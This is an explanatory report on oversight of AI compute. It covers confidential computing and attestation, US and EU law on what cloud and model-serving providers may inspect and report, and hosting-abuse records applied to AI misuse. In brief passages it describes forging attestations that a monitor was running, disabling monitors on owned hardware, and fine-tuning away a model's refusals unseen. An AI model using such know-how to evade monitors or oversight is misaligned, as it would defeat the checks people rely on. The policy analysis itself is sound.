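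Nvidia sells confidential computing in three forms. Confidential virtual machines protect one customer's virtual machine from the host, and confidential containers do the same for smaller packages of software. Nvidia added the third form, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Confidential Bare Metal lets a model developer run its own software on whole servers that someone else owns. Nvidia describes this as keeping the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary".

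The bare-metal product is for developers that want to run their models on more clouds without giving the cloud providers access to the weights. The AI company Cohere plans to use it in its Model Vault service, and Google Cloud is extending support to machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale also support Nvidia's confidential computing in some form.

Google Cloud already had other options. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with a smaller Blackwell chip in June. It also announced that Confidential Space, a service for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to each other, could now use Nvidia's Hopper chips. Customers of that service can have Intel check the attestation instead of Google, which is useful because a customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider has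 little reason to rely on the provider's own check.

AWS sells Nitro Enclaves, which protect workloads running on the CPU. Ansari found that AWS didn't extend this kind of protection to Bedrock's model interface.

Nvidia's confidential computing slows its chips only slightly. In Nvidia's own test of a model with 397 billion weights on B300 chips, tokens produced per second fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss across the 14 settings tested was just under 4%, so a service that needed 1,000 chips without protection would need about 1,040 with it. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which only two of the 14 settings reached. The test covered serving a model on one type of server, and training across thousands of chips might slow down more.

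Availability varies by chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, didn't yet support confidential computing. A developer that runs the same model on several kinds of chip may therefore be able to protect some copies better than others.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the most complete system in wide use. It handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Apple requires the servers to keep nothing from a request after answering it and to give Apple staff no privileged access. Attackers must be unable to target a particular user, and outside researchers must be able to verify that the system meets these requirements.

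Private Cloud Compute first ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and its devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the enclave for this project. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview period.

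Apple can do this because it controls the devices, the server software and the product. Its rule against keeping data leaves no history to search for patterns of misuse. The rule may be reasonable for a phone assistant, but it would be much riskier for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

For most other customers, little seems to have changed since May 2026, when Ansari reviewed companies' documentation and found that none of the model interfaces from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock let a customer verify that a request had run inside an enclave. Ansari blamed this on companies' product decisions, not on missing technology. The later announcements from Nvidia, Google and Apple add protected machines and a service for Apple's users, but not attestation for those four interfaces. The 2026 essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* suggests that OpenAI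 and Anthropic are probably building something similar.

A customer who wants attested answers can already build a service on confidential machines, and Google offers free software for encrypting prompts sent to an enclave. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil sell ready-made interfaces that check the attestation automatically. But quality varies. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public tracker that tests such services, couldn't obtain an attestation for at least one model sold as encrypted. It warns that passing its tests doesn't prove a service is private from end to end.

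### When the owner of the machine is the adversary

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated several confidential-computing systems. The chip makers say their guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

This matters little against a remote hacker, or a cloud employee who can log in to the systems but can't enter the building. If the suspect is the cloud itself, however, it can open its own servers and take as long as it likes. The developer in the hospital example would then be relying on the cloud's guards, contract and reputation, much as it would without an enclave. RAND therefore recommends enclaves with protection against physical attack for the top two security levels.

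Besides reading one machine's memory, an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could forge attestations, including one that a monitor was running when it wasn't. Apple tries to limit this danger on Google Cloud by keeping a permanent record of every server in the system. For the parts most useful to an attacker, it also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent companies, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough.

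The same weakness is less serious when a cloud is checking on a customer. The customer rents the machine remotely and can't open it, so the cloud can trust an attestation that a monitor was included more. Confidential computing may therefore be better at proving to a cloud what its customer is running than at hiding a developer's weights from a determined cloud.

That advantage disappears if the customer owns the machines. Nvidia promotes a system from Dell and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that protects a model's weights on a customer's own premises. A customer who wanted to copy the weights or disable a monitor would also have access to the machines.

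A regulator may trust neither the customer nor the cloud provider, especially if one company is both. Ansari argues that the hardware should then be tamper-evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic. Seals would show that someone had opened a server, if inspectors could visit the building to check them.

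## What the law allows and requires each layer to look at

Confidential computing can make it impossible for a cloud company to read a customer's data. On ordinary machines, the company often could read the data, but statutes and contracts restrict when it may do so. In the United States and the European Union, the law leaves companies fairly free to look for misuse of their own services but makes it hard for a government to order them to search everyone.

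### What a company may read in the United States

The Wiretap Act covers communications on their way to the recipient, and the Stored Communications Act covers those that a company has stored.

The Stored Communications Act (U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*) makes it a crime to access stored communications without permission, but it exempts access that the service's own provider authorises. A cloud company that opens a customer's file therefore doesn't commit this crime, though it may well break its contract. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal article on using cloud companies to monitor AI development, describes how strict those contracts are. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, but it also reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its rules, so its promise is weaker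 once it has a reason to suspect someone. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

Reading prompts as they arrive could count as interception under the Wiretap Act. The act, in the U.S. Code (2023), allows a communications provider to intercept messages when this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's own "rights or property". This exception fits a platform looking for stolen keys or attacks on its systems, but it fits less well when the platform is looking for questions about viruses, because the possible victims are people other than the provider.

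Consent is a safer basis. Under federal law, one party to a communication can consent to its interception, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or tort. A platform might also argue that it is a party itself, since users address their questions to its model. Some states, including California, require consent from all parties.

In practice, the laboratory firm consents to the filters, the storage and any human review by accepting a platform's terms. Under the Stored Communications Act, the subscriber to a service that stores or processes data on its behalf can consent to disclosure, so the firm's agreement can cover text that its users wrote. Those users may never have seen the platform's terms, so the firm has good reason to describe the monitoring in the terms it gives them.

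The law restricts disclosing text more than reading it. Part of the ban on disclosure covers companies that hold text solely to store or process it and are not authorized to read it for any other service. A platform whose terms let it use prompts for other purposes may fall outside that part.

Suppose a reviewer at the platform reads a message in which the firm's user plans to release a virus tomorrow. The act lets the platform tell the authorities at once if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. If the danger is less immediate, the platform needs another exception. One covers evidence of a crime if the company found it inadvertently, but a platform that was searching for such messages can't easily claim that. It would have to rely on the exceptions for consent or for protecting its own service.

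All these exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it. To compel it, the police generally need a warrant for the text, but a subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and payment details.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

Child sexual abuse material is the main exception. 18 U.S.C. § 2258A requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that deliberately fails to report currently faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Smaller companies face up to $600,000 and then up to $850,000.

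The US law requires cloud companies to report this material but expressly does not require them to monitor their users or the content of their communications. Heim and colleagues, however, describe laws on this material as requiring companies to detect it as well. An infrastructure provider that never opens its customers' disks will rarely have anything to report, so the law gives a company that would rather not know about the material a reason not to look for it.

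Many companies look anyway, because they don't want this material on their services. They often hash each image and compare the result with the hashes of known illegal images. That works for copies of an existing picture but not for a newly written question about a virus. Providers also have no comparable federal duty to report such a question.

### Why a compelled search is different

Congress had a constitutional reason not to require companies to search. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting for themselves. But if a company searches on the government's behalf, courts may treat it as a government agent, and a defendant can ask the court to exclude what it found. A law that required every cloud provider to search could therefore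 make offenders harder to convict.

American courts use different tests for when a company becomes a government agent. According to Lu, some courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government.

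In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't a government agent when it used hashes to find illegal images in a customer's files, because the law required Google to report what it found but not to search. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring. A company can easily meet that standard if it chose to monitor before anyone required it to.

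Lu argues that infrastructure providers would find it harder to show that they examine customers' models for their own reasons. They monitor their machines for performance and security, but they have given no public sign of examining the models that customers train, so a new law requiring it would appear to be their reason for starting. The government could reply that the providers' rules already forbid malicious use, which gives them a business interest in catching it. A model-serving platform could make that argument more convincingly, since it already screens prompts on its own initiative.

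A private search can also become a government search when the government encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules authorised but didn't require. The Court upheld the tests, even without warrants, because of the need for railway safety. A government could likewise defend compulsory AI monitoring as a safety measure rather than a criminal investigation. But people who rent servers are a much broader group than railway workers in safety-sensitive jobs.

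If a company that isn't acting as a government agent passes a flagged file to the police, they can repeat the company's search without a warrant but can't go beyond it. Appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when software flagged the file and no employee opened it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the court held that the government needed a warrant to look at images that nobody at Google had viewed. The court in *Miller* allowed police to open such files without a warrant because Google's matching was reliable enough that opening them revealed nothing new.

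This disagreement matters for AI platforms because their classifiers flag new text, not copies of something an employee has already seen. Opening a flagged conversation will usually reveal much more than the flag did, so even a court that followed *Miller* might require a warrant. Anthropic and OpenAI have safeguards designed to keep their staff from reading conversations, which makes this more likely because the company may have seen only the flag.

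A customer's agreement to the terms of service may remove the need for a warrant, but courts disagree about that too. A California federal court held in 2020 that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's search by accepting its terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a case about email, an appeals court held that a provider's right of access didn't end the customer's expectation of privacy. It compared the provider's access to the access third parties can have to a rented room. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) asked the Supreme Court in October to resolve the question on behalf of a man who had lost in a third appeals court in May. That court held that he had given up his rights in stored files by accepting the terms.

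### Why usage records get less protection

Nearly all of these cases concern the contents of people's files and messages. The strongest argument for monitoring by infrastructure providers is that they can use chip-hours, power draw and invoices, which contain none of that content.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from Supreme Court cases about bank records in 1976 and dialled telephone numbers in 1979, according to the technology trade group CCIA. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way, because providers keep them for routine business, but expects encrypted training data to stay protected, because the customer has deliberately hidden it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees about encryption. He compares it to writing in a language the police can't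 read, which has never made it illegal for them to try to read it.

In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that make banks keep records and report large cash transactions. That ruling is a precedent for making cloud companies report customers above a computing threshold, since the reporting rule would be much the same.

But the doctrine has since narrowed. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google's records of which phones were nearby. The government argued that the defendant had given up his privacy by letting Google record his location. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining the records was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been valid.

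Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared location records to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also continued to distinguish such records from bank records and telephone numbers, which reveal less. Solove (2026) concludes in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* that the ruling "dramatically" curtails the third-party doctrine.

A conversation with a chatbot seems much closer to an email than to a bank record. But Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a pre-*Chatrie* Pennsylvania ruling that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Chatrie* makes that ruling harder to extend, and a prompt is often longer and more personal than a search.

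The invoice for the laboratory firm's eight chips is closer to a bank record, so *Chatrie* probably doesn't protect it. Records of when and where a named person logs in to a chatbot could be more revealing, and courts may treat them differently.

Lu recognises that this creates a trade-off. The information a government can most safely demand is also the information that says least about danger.

### Orders to give opinions or break encryption

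The First Amendment limits the government's power to make cloud companies speak, and this can include making them submit reports. Courts usually allow compulsory business disclosures if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks that requiring companies to report a customer's name, IP address and computing use would easily pass this test.

The US rule proposed in January 2024, under the since-revoked executive order, went further. It would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that people could use in cyberattacks, but it didn't explain how to judge whether a model could be used that way. It covered only runs that a provider knew about, so it probably wouldn't have made providers into government agents. But a prediction about what an unfinished model could do is an opinion, and courts apply a stricter test when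 the government compels opinions.

Lu also argues that the government can't make a provider write software to break its own encryption. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, and such an order would make a provider that advertises privacy build something that contradicts its message. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never decided.

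This argument is less certain than the one about searches. Several scholars think that code which simply performs a task isn't speech and therefore isn't protected by the First Amendment. An order to unlock one suspect's machine would also be much easier to defend than one that weakened encryption for every customer.

Goemans and colleagues consider automated monitoring of prompts at the cloud level technically conceivable, but they question whether it would be legal or commercially workable on the necessary scale. They add that nobody has studied the question in depth.

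### The European rules for intermediaries

The European Union limits compulsory monitoring through ordinary legislation. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online intermediaries since February 2024, places more duties on those that are more involved with the material they handle.

- A conduit, such as an internet access provider, only carries data. It isn't liable for illegal material if it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the contents.
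- A cache keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. It must remove its copy quickly once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
- A host stores data at a customer's request. It isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows.

The act's preamble gives content delivery networks as an example of caching services, and cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting services. When Cloudflare only speeds up delivery of a nudify site, it may therefore have lighter duties than the company that stores it. Social networks and other services that spread users' material to the public have further duties, which don't usually extend to a cloud company that only supplies the machines those services run on.

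The act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what any of these companies carry or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. A court can still order a company to look for particular material. In 2019, for example, the EU's highest court allowed an order that made Facebook remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal. A duty to read every customer's prompts would almost certainly be too broad, but a duty to report chip-hours is easier to defend because the provider generates those figures itself.

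Companies may search voluntarily, and doing so in good faith doesn't by itself remove their protection. But if a search gives a host knowledge of illegal material, the host has to act. A cautious company might therefore decide that not looking is safer, much as it might under the US reporting law.

The act relies on complaints instead of general monitoring. Every host must give people an easy way to report illegal material. A complaint gives the host legal knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide promptly and fairly, and give its reasons to a customer whose material it removes. This method suits a nudify site, which victims and researchers can visit, but not the laboratory chatbot, because nobody outside the conversation sees the question about viruses.

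In Europe, a host that becomes aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, which is a broader duty than the American one. Once a reviewer reads the message about releasing a virus, European law requires the platform to report it if the platform counts as a host, while American law only allows the platform to report it.

It is uncertain whether a model-serving platform counts as a host. The protection for hosts covers information that customers provide, but the platform's own machines produce the model's answers. A platform that stores prompts looks like a host for the prompts, but it can't safely assume the same protection for the answers.

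### Whose data the cloud is reading

How European data-protection law applies also depends on whether an organization is a "controller", which decides why personal data is used, or a "processor", which handles the data for the controller and under its instructions. A hospital that stores patients' letters in the cloud is normally the controller, and the cloud company is its processor.

A processor that starts using the letters for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the cloud company read them for signs of misuse without the hospital's instruction or a legal requirement, it would need its own legal basis. Preventing abuse of the service might qualify as a "legitimate interest", but that isn't enough for health data, which needs one of a short list of stronger justifications.

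The hospital can instead instruct the cloud company to monitor for misuse as part of the service. The contract therefore matters as much in Europe as in the United States. A platform that writes monitoring into its terms is in a much better position than an infrastructure provider that has promised not to look. The platform must still limit what it collects and how long it keeps the data. If it also uses the text to investigate customers across its whole service, it may become a controller for that work despite the contract.

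When somebody steals personal data, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller normally has 72 hours to inform the regulator. Stolen model weights don't necessarily contain personal data, so these duties may not apply to them. The EU cybersecurity law NIS2 partly fills this gap because it applies directly to cloud and data-centre companies and requires them to give an early warning of a significant security incident within 24 hours.

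### Where frontier-AI laws put their duties

Laws on the most powerful models mostly regulate the company that trained the model rather than cloud providers. Goemans and colleagues note that many regulatory efforts focus on these companies' decisions about developing and releasing models.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. If a cloud provider owns that infrastructure, the developer has to get the necessary protection through its contract with the provider. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice under the act commit to reporting serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

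California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If someone copied a model from a rented data centre and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this rule.

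New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws makes a company responsible just for renting out the machines that someone else's model runs on, though Amazon or Google can fall under them as the developer of its own models. The laws also largely don't cover a platform that serves another company's model without changing it.

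California nearly took a different approach. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have bound anyone operating a large "computing cluster". When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- establish who the customer was and how it was paying
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- record the IP addresses that the customer used and the time of each login
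- keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly

The bill defined a cluster as machines joined by a fast network with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. With chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, that is:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The laboratory firm's eight chips have 1/12,500 of the cluster's capacity, so the bill would not have addressed dangerous fine-tuning on a single server.

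Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Most of the cluster duties concerned identity and records, which Lu considers the safest things for a government to demand, so a similar law would have a fair chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, particularly if it didn't make operators judge what a customer's model could do. SB 53, which California passed a year later, left out the cluster duties.

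The table sets out the main rules in early December 2026, leaving aside court orders, sanctions and export controls.

| Layer | What it may inspect | What it must inspect | What it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure provider | Billing records and telemetry; customers' files only as far as contracts and privacy law allow | Nothing in general; in the EU, material that people complain about | US: child sexual abuse material it knows about. EU: suspected threats to life it learns of, significant security incidents, and personal-data breaches (to the customer) |
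| Model-serving platform | Prompts and answers, within its terms and privacy law | Nothing in general; in the EU, complaints, if it counts as a host | US: child sexual abuse material it knows about. EU: personal-data breaches (to the customer) and, if it counts as a host, suspected threats to life |
| Application host | Its users' accounts and conversations, within its terms and privacy law | Nothing in general; in the EU, complaints about material it hosts and, from December 2027, the working of most high-risk AI systems it deploys | US: child sexual abuse material it knows about, if it carries or stores users' communications. EU: personal-data breaches (to the regulator) and, if it is a host, suspected threats to life |
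| Model developer | Text sent to its own interface; elsewhere, only what the platform or customer shares | EU: its own models with systemic risk. California: large developers must assess their frontier models as their published frameworks describe | EU: serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. California: critical safety incidents. New York: the same from January 2027 |

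## What the record of hosting abuse shows

Infrastructure companies have dealt with spam, malware, phishing and illegal images for decades, mostly in response to complaints. The EU now requires many of them to publish figures on how they handle those complaints. The figures are a useful guide to what a company can do about a customer whose data it doesn't read.

### From complaint to suspension

Worldstream, a Dutch company that rents out whole physical servers and normally can't log in to them, resembles the bare-metal provider in route (d). According to its *DSA Transparency Report 2024* (2025), staff who receive a complaint check that the server is on Worldstream's network and that the complaint includes enough evidence. They may then ask the customer to remove the material by a deadline. If the customer does nothing, or the case is urgent, Worldstream can restrict or suspend the service.

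When the customer is a reseller, it has to forward the complaint to its own customer, who may be another reseller. The host can't delete the offending file itself because it has no login to the server.

In 2024 Worldstream received 27,219 complaints and acted on about 6% of them, partly because 76% concerned material that wasn't on its network. Nearly all of them (97%) alleged copyright or trademark infringement. Worldstream acted on 54% of the 79 complaints about child sexual abuse material and 44% of the 115 about spam, but only 19% of the 336 about attacks, scanning and malware.

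Worldstream acted on its own initiative 17 times that year and 1,610 times after a complaint. It acts unprompted mainly when an attack shows up in its network traffic or the same account keeps causing trouble. Authorities sent it 204 orders for information, which it answered in a median of 24 hours, and no orders to remove material.

Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* (2025) also describes companies that have no direct access to customers' content and depend on outside reports. But it mentions algorithms that detect forbidden content, which is hard to reconcile with having no direct access. Hosts' descriptions of their own monitoring therefore deserve some caution.

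A content delivery network is further from the source than a host is. When Cloudflare only speeds up or protects a site, it generally forwards complaints to the host that stores the site, according to its *Transparency Report H2 2025*. If Cloudflare blocks such a site, the site can come back by leaving Cloudflare. Akamai's *DSA transparency report 2025* similarly warns that removing material from Akamai's network leaves the original in place.

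### How fast hosts respond

Worldstream's median time to act was 48 hours. Cloudflare's depended on whether it could resolve the complaint automatically. In the second half of 2025, it received 258,592 reports of phishing on services where it stores the content, and it resolved 89% of them automatically, in a median of less than an hour. Complaints that a person had to handle took a median of 154 hours, including the time the customer had to respond.

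Phishing detection suits automation because software can visit a fake bank login page, which has to be public to work. Threats are harder to judge, and Cloudflare or its customers acted on only seven of 176 reports of them. Cloudflare also looked for signs connecting abusive accounts and automatically ended storage services for 59,843 related accounts. Anthropic used the same approach against distillation.

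NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, also notifies companies of such material on their services and records how long they take to respond. NCMEC (2024) published these averages for 2023:

| Company | Notices | Average days to respond or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner | 2,120 | 0.96 |
| Cloudflare | 5,183 | 1.53 |
| OVH (France) | 785 | 1.71 |
| Amazon | 200 | 1.81 |
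| DigitalOcean | 156 | 3.54 |
| Offshore Racks | 3,520 | 7.50 |
| IPXO | 6,583 | 8.42 |

The list covers only companies that responded, so it leaves out the worst ones. IPXO's response times may be slow because it leases internet addresses instead of servers, so a complaint has to pass through more parties to reach whoever controls the machine.

Most hosts cooperate when the material is clearly illegal. The German internet industry's association, eco (2025), reported that about 99% of the illegal material it reported to providers was taken down. Police orders to remove terrorist material fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because more hosts had already complied with an informal request, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026).

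Many customers cooperate too. Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2025* reports an average of 1.22 days to act on notices from child-protection hotlines. When a notice concerned an AWS customer, the customer fixed the problem without further intervention 91% of the time, presumably because somebody else had misused the site and the customer was glad to know.

### Who reports child abuse images

US companies have to report child sexual abuse material they find, but they don't have to search for it, so their report counts show which companies search. Companies file these reports through the CyberTipline, and the figures below come from NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024).

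| Company | Main service | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Social network | 17,838,422 |
| Instagram | Social network | 11,430,007 |
| Dropbox | File storage for the public | 54,045 |
| Amazon Photos | Photo storage for the public | 25,497 |
| Cloudflare | Content delivery and security | 10,576 |
| OpenAI | AI models and ChatGPT | 329 |
| DigitalOcean | Rented servers | 80 |
| Linode | Rented servers | 26 |
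| OVH US | Rented servers | 20 |
| Anthropic | AI models and Claude | 1 |

The three server companies made 126 of 35.9 million reports, or about one in 285,000. So few reports doesn't mean their machines were free of abuse material, since NCMEC sent DigitalOcean 156 notices that year, nearly twice the number of reports it made.

Amazon's services detect illegal images differently depending on their layer in the stack. Amazon Photos compares uploaded pictures with the hashes of known illegal images, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. Notices from hotlines about all of Amazon's services, including AWS, led the company to confirm 595 items. As the application host, Amazon Photos handles every picture, while AWS usually learns of an illegal image when an outsider finds it.

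Cloudflare's total is high for an infrastructure company, but most of its reports also start with complaints. In the second half of 2025, it passed on 6,347 reports from its abuse form and 204 from a scanning tool that customers can switch on. The 204 figure understates how much the tool found, because Cloudflare had begun combining its findings into daily reports.

A large number of reports can also overstate the abuse found. In January 2026 The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) described experts' shock at hundreds of thousands of reports about material that Amazon had found while preparing data for its AI models. Amazon eventually counted 1,098,047 such reports. Its staff reviewed them and retracted the 99.6% that were false positives, leaving 4,376 real ones. An oversensitive filter was acceptable for cleaning training data, because removing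 a harmless picture does almost no damage, but sending every match to investigators was a much worse idea.

Requiring companies to report abuse can still help, even when they don't have to search for it. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking. *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026) states that companies made 8,480 reports of it in 2023, when reporting was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025. But the duty mostly draws information from companies that already have it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that just over 300 of more than 2,000 registered companies reported anything that year, and five of them made over 75% of the reports.

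### Bulletproof hosting

Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in the United States and five other countries, defines a "bulletproof" host as one that knowingly rents infrastructure to cybercriminals. Such a host may use temporary email addresses to answer complaints or demand excessive paperwork before acting.

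Many bulletproof hosts rent servers from legitimate companies, which may not know who is using them. When Dutch police seized the records of a bulletproof host called MaxiDed in 2018, researchers found that it had offered servers from hundreds of ordinary providers. No single supplier could have shut it down, but its profit margins were so thin that a small increase in costs might have put it out of business.

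In an earlier case, in November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian host used by spammers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two thirds almost immediately, but returned to its earlier level about four months later.

In 2025 governments turned to sanctions, which forbid their citizens and companies to do business with a named host. In February, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host accused of serving the LockBit ransomware gang. The next day, Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline. Police could physically seize the machines because they were in Amsterdam.

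Aeza Group, another Russian host, was harder to stop. The United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025 (US Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). According to the security company Silent Push, within three weeks Aeza had begun moving its internet addresses to a network registered to a company called Hypercore.

Each network on the internet has an identifying number, and defenders can block all traffic from that number. CISA and its partners point out that a host can get a new number in two to five business days. The host can then move its addresses to the new number, and the criminals' websites may not need to move. Bulletproof hosts also often spread their addresses across several networks, so blocking a whole network can cut off honest customers.

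On 19 November the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza. The same day, they and Australia sanctioned Media Land, whose infrastructure had served the ransomware gangs LockBit, BlackSuit and Play, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reported that the American measures covered three of Media Land's leaders and three affiliated businesses. One of the leaders, general director Aleksandr Volosovik, used the name "Yalishanda". He and a colleague had served cybercriminals for ten years, according to the Australian Federal Police (2025).

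Sanctions can cut a host off from Western suppliers and payments, but they don't shut down a server in Russia. CISA and its partners therefore published their guidance on the day of the November sanctions, with advice for the networks that carry a bulletproof host's traffic. Internet providers could agree to block a host's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and renew the block until somebody removes the abusive customers. They could write this rule into their contracts for exchanging traffic.

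The guidance also recommends that providers check a customer's identity before renting anything to them. A provider might ask a new customer to make a one-cent bank payment, or to send a code from their contact address, since some criminals use addresses that can only receive messages. These checks are cheap, and MaxiDed's thin margins suggest that even modest checks could hurt a reseller that needs many accounts.

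CISA and its partners hope this will push criminals towards legitimate providers that respond to complaints and the police. Criminals could still host their operations there, but investigators would have a better chance of reaching them.

In January 2026, Microsoft used court orders to seize the websites of RedVDS, which sold cheap virtual Windows machines to fraudsters. RedVDS also rented its servers from outside hosting companies. Seizing the websites was quicker than asking each of those companies to find the machines.

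### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The articles were based partly on sources inside the Israeli military and described a huge archive in a Dutch data centre.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines. After the August articles, it hired outside lawyers for a second review.

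On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and hadn't read any of the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

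The case shows that a host can act against a customer without reading its data, but Microsoft needed a specific accusation first. A film archive could have an equally large storage bill, so the bill became evidence only once journalists had described what the customer was storing and where. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft couldn't obtain because of its privacy promises.

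Microsoft also had unusually good records, because a government ministry has contracts, meetings and a long correspondence with its supplier. Our laboratory firm, which might rent eight chips through a website, would leave little more than an invoice and some login times.

The action was precise in one respect, since Microsoft withdrew particular services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. But it came about seven weeks after the first article. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of that article, and its sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS. At 100 gigabits a second, the transfer would have taken:

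6.4 × 10^16 bits ÷ 10^11 bits a second = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days

The cutoff still took away services that the unit had been using. It probably didn't deprive the unit of the recordings.

### Applying this to AI

Complaints work when outsiders can see the abuse. *Types of Reports*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, shows that 449,549 of the 451,210 reports the hotline assessed in 2025 were of web addresses. An AI agent attacking a hospital from a rented server would also be visible to outsiders, because the hospital's logs would contain the server's internet address, which the host can trace to a customer.

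A private fine-tuning job produces no such evidence. Nobody outside the machine sees that the training has stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and the model causes no harm until someone uses it. If infrastructure providers handled AI the way Worldstream handles websites, they would hear about some attacks carried out with AI but almost never about the preparation for them.

Providers would also hear of misuse too late to stop a short job. The fine-tuning job on eight chips takes ten hours, while Worldstream's median response time is 48 hours. A 90-day training run on 10,000 chips leaves more time to respond. Even Cloudflare's slower median of 154 hours is only 7% of that run, so a provider that received a credible complaint in the first weeks could stop the run before it produced much.

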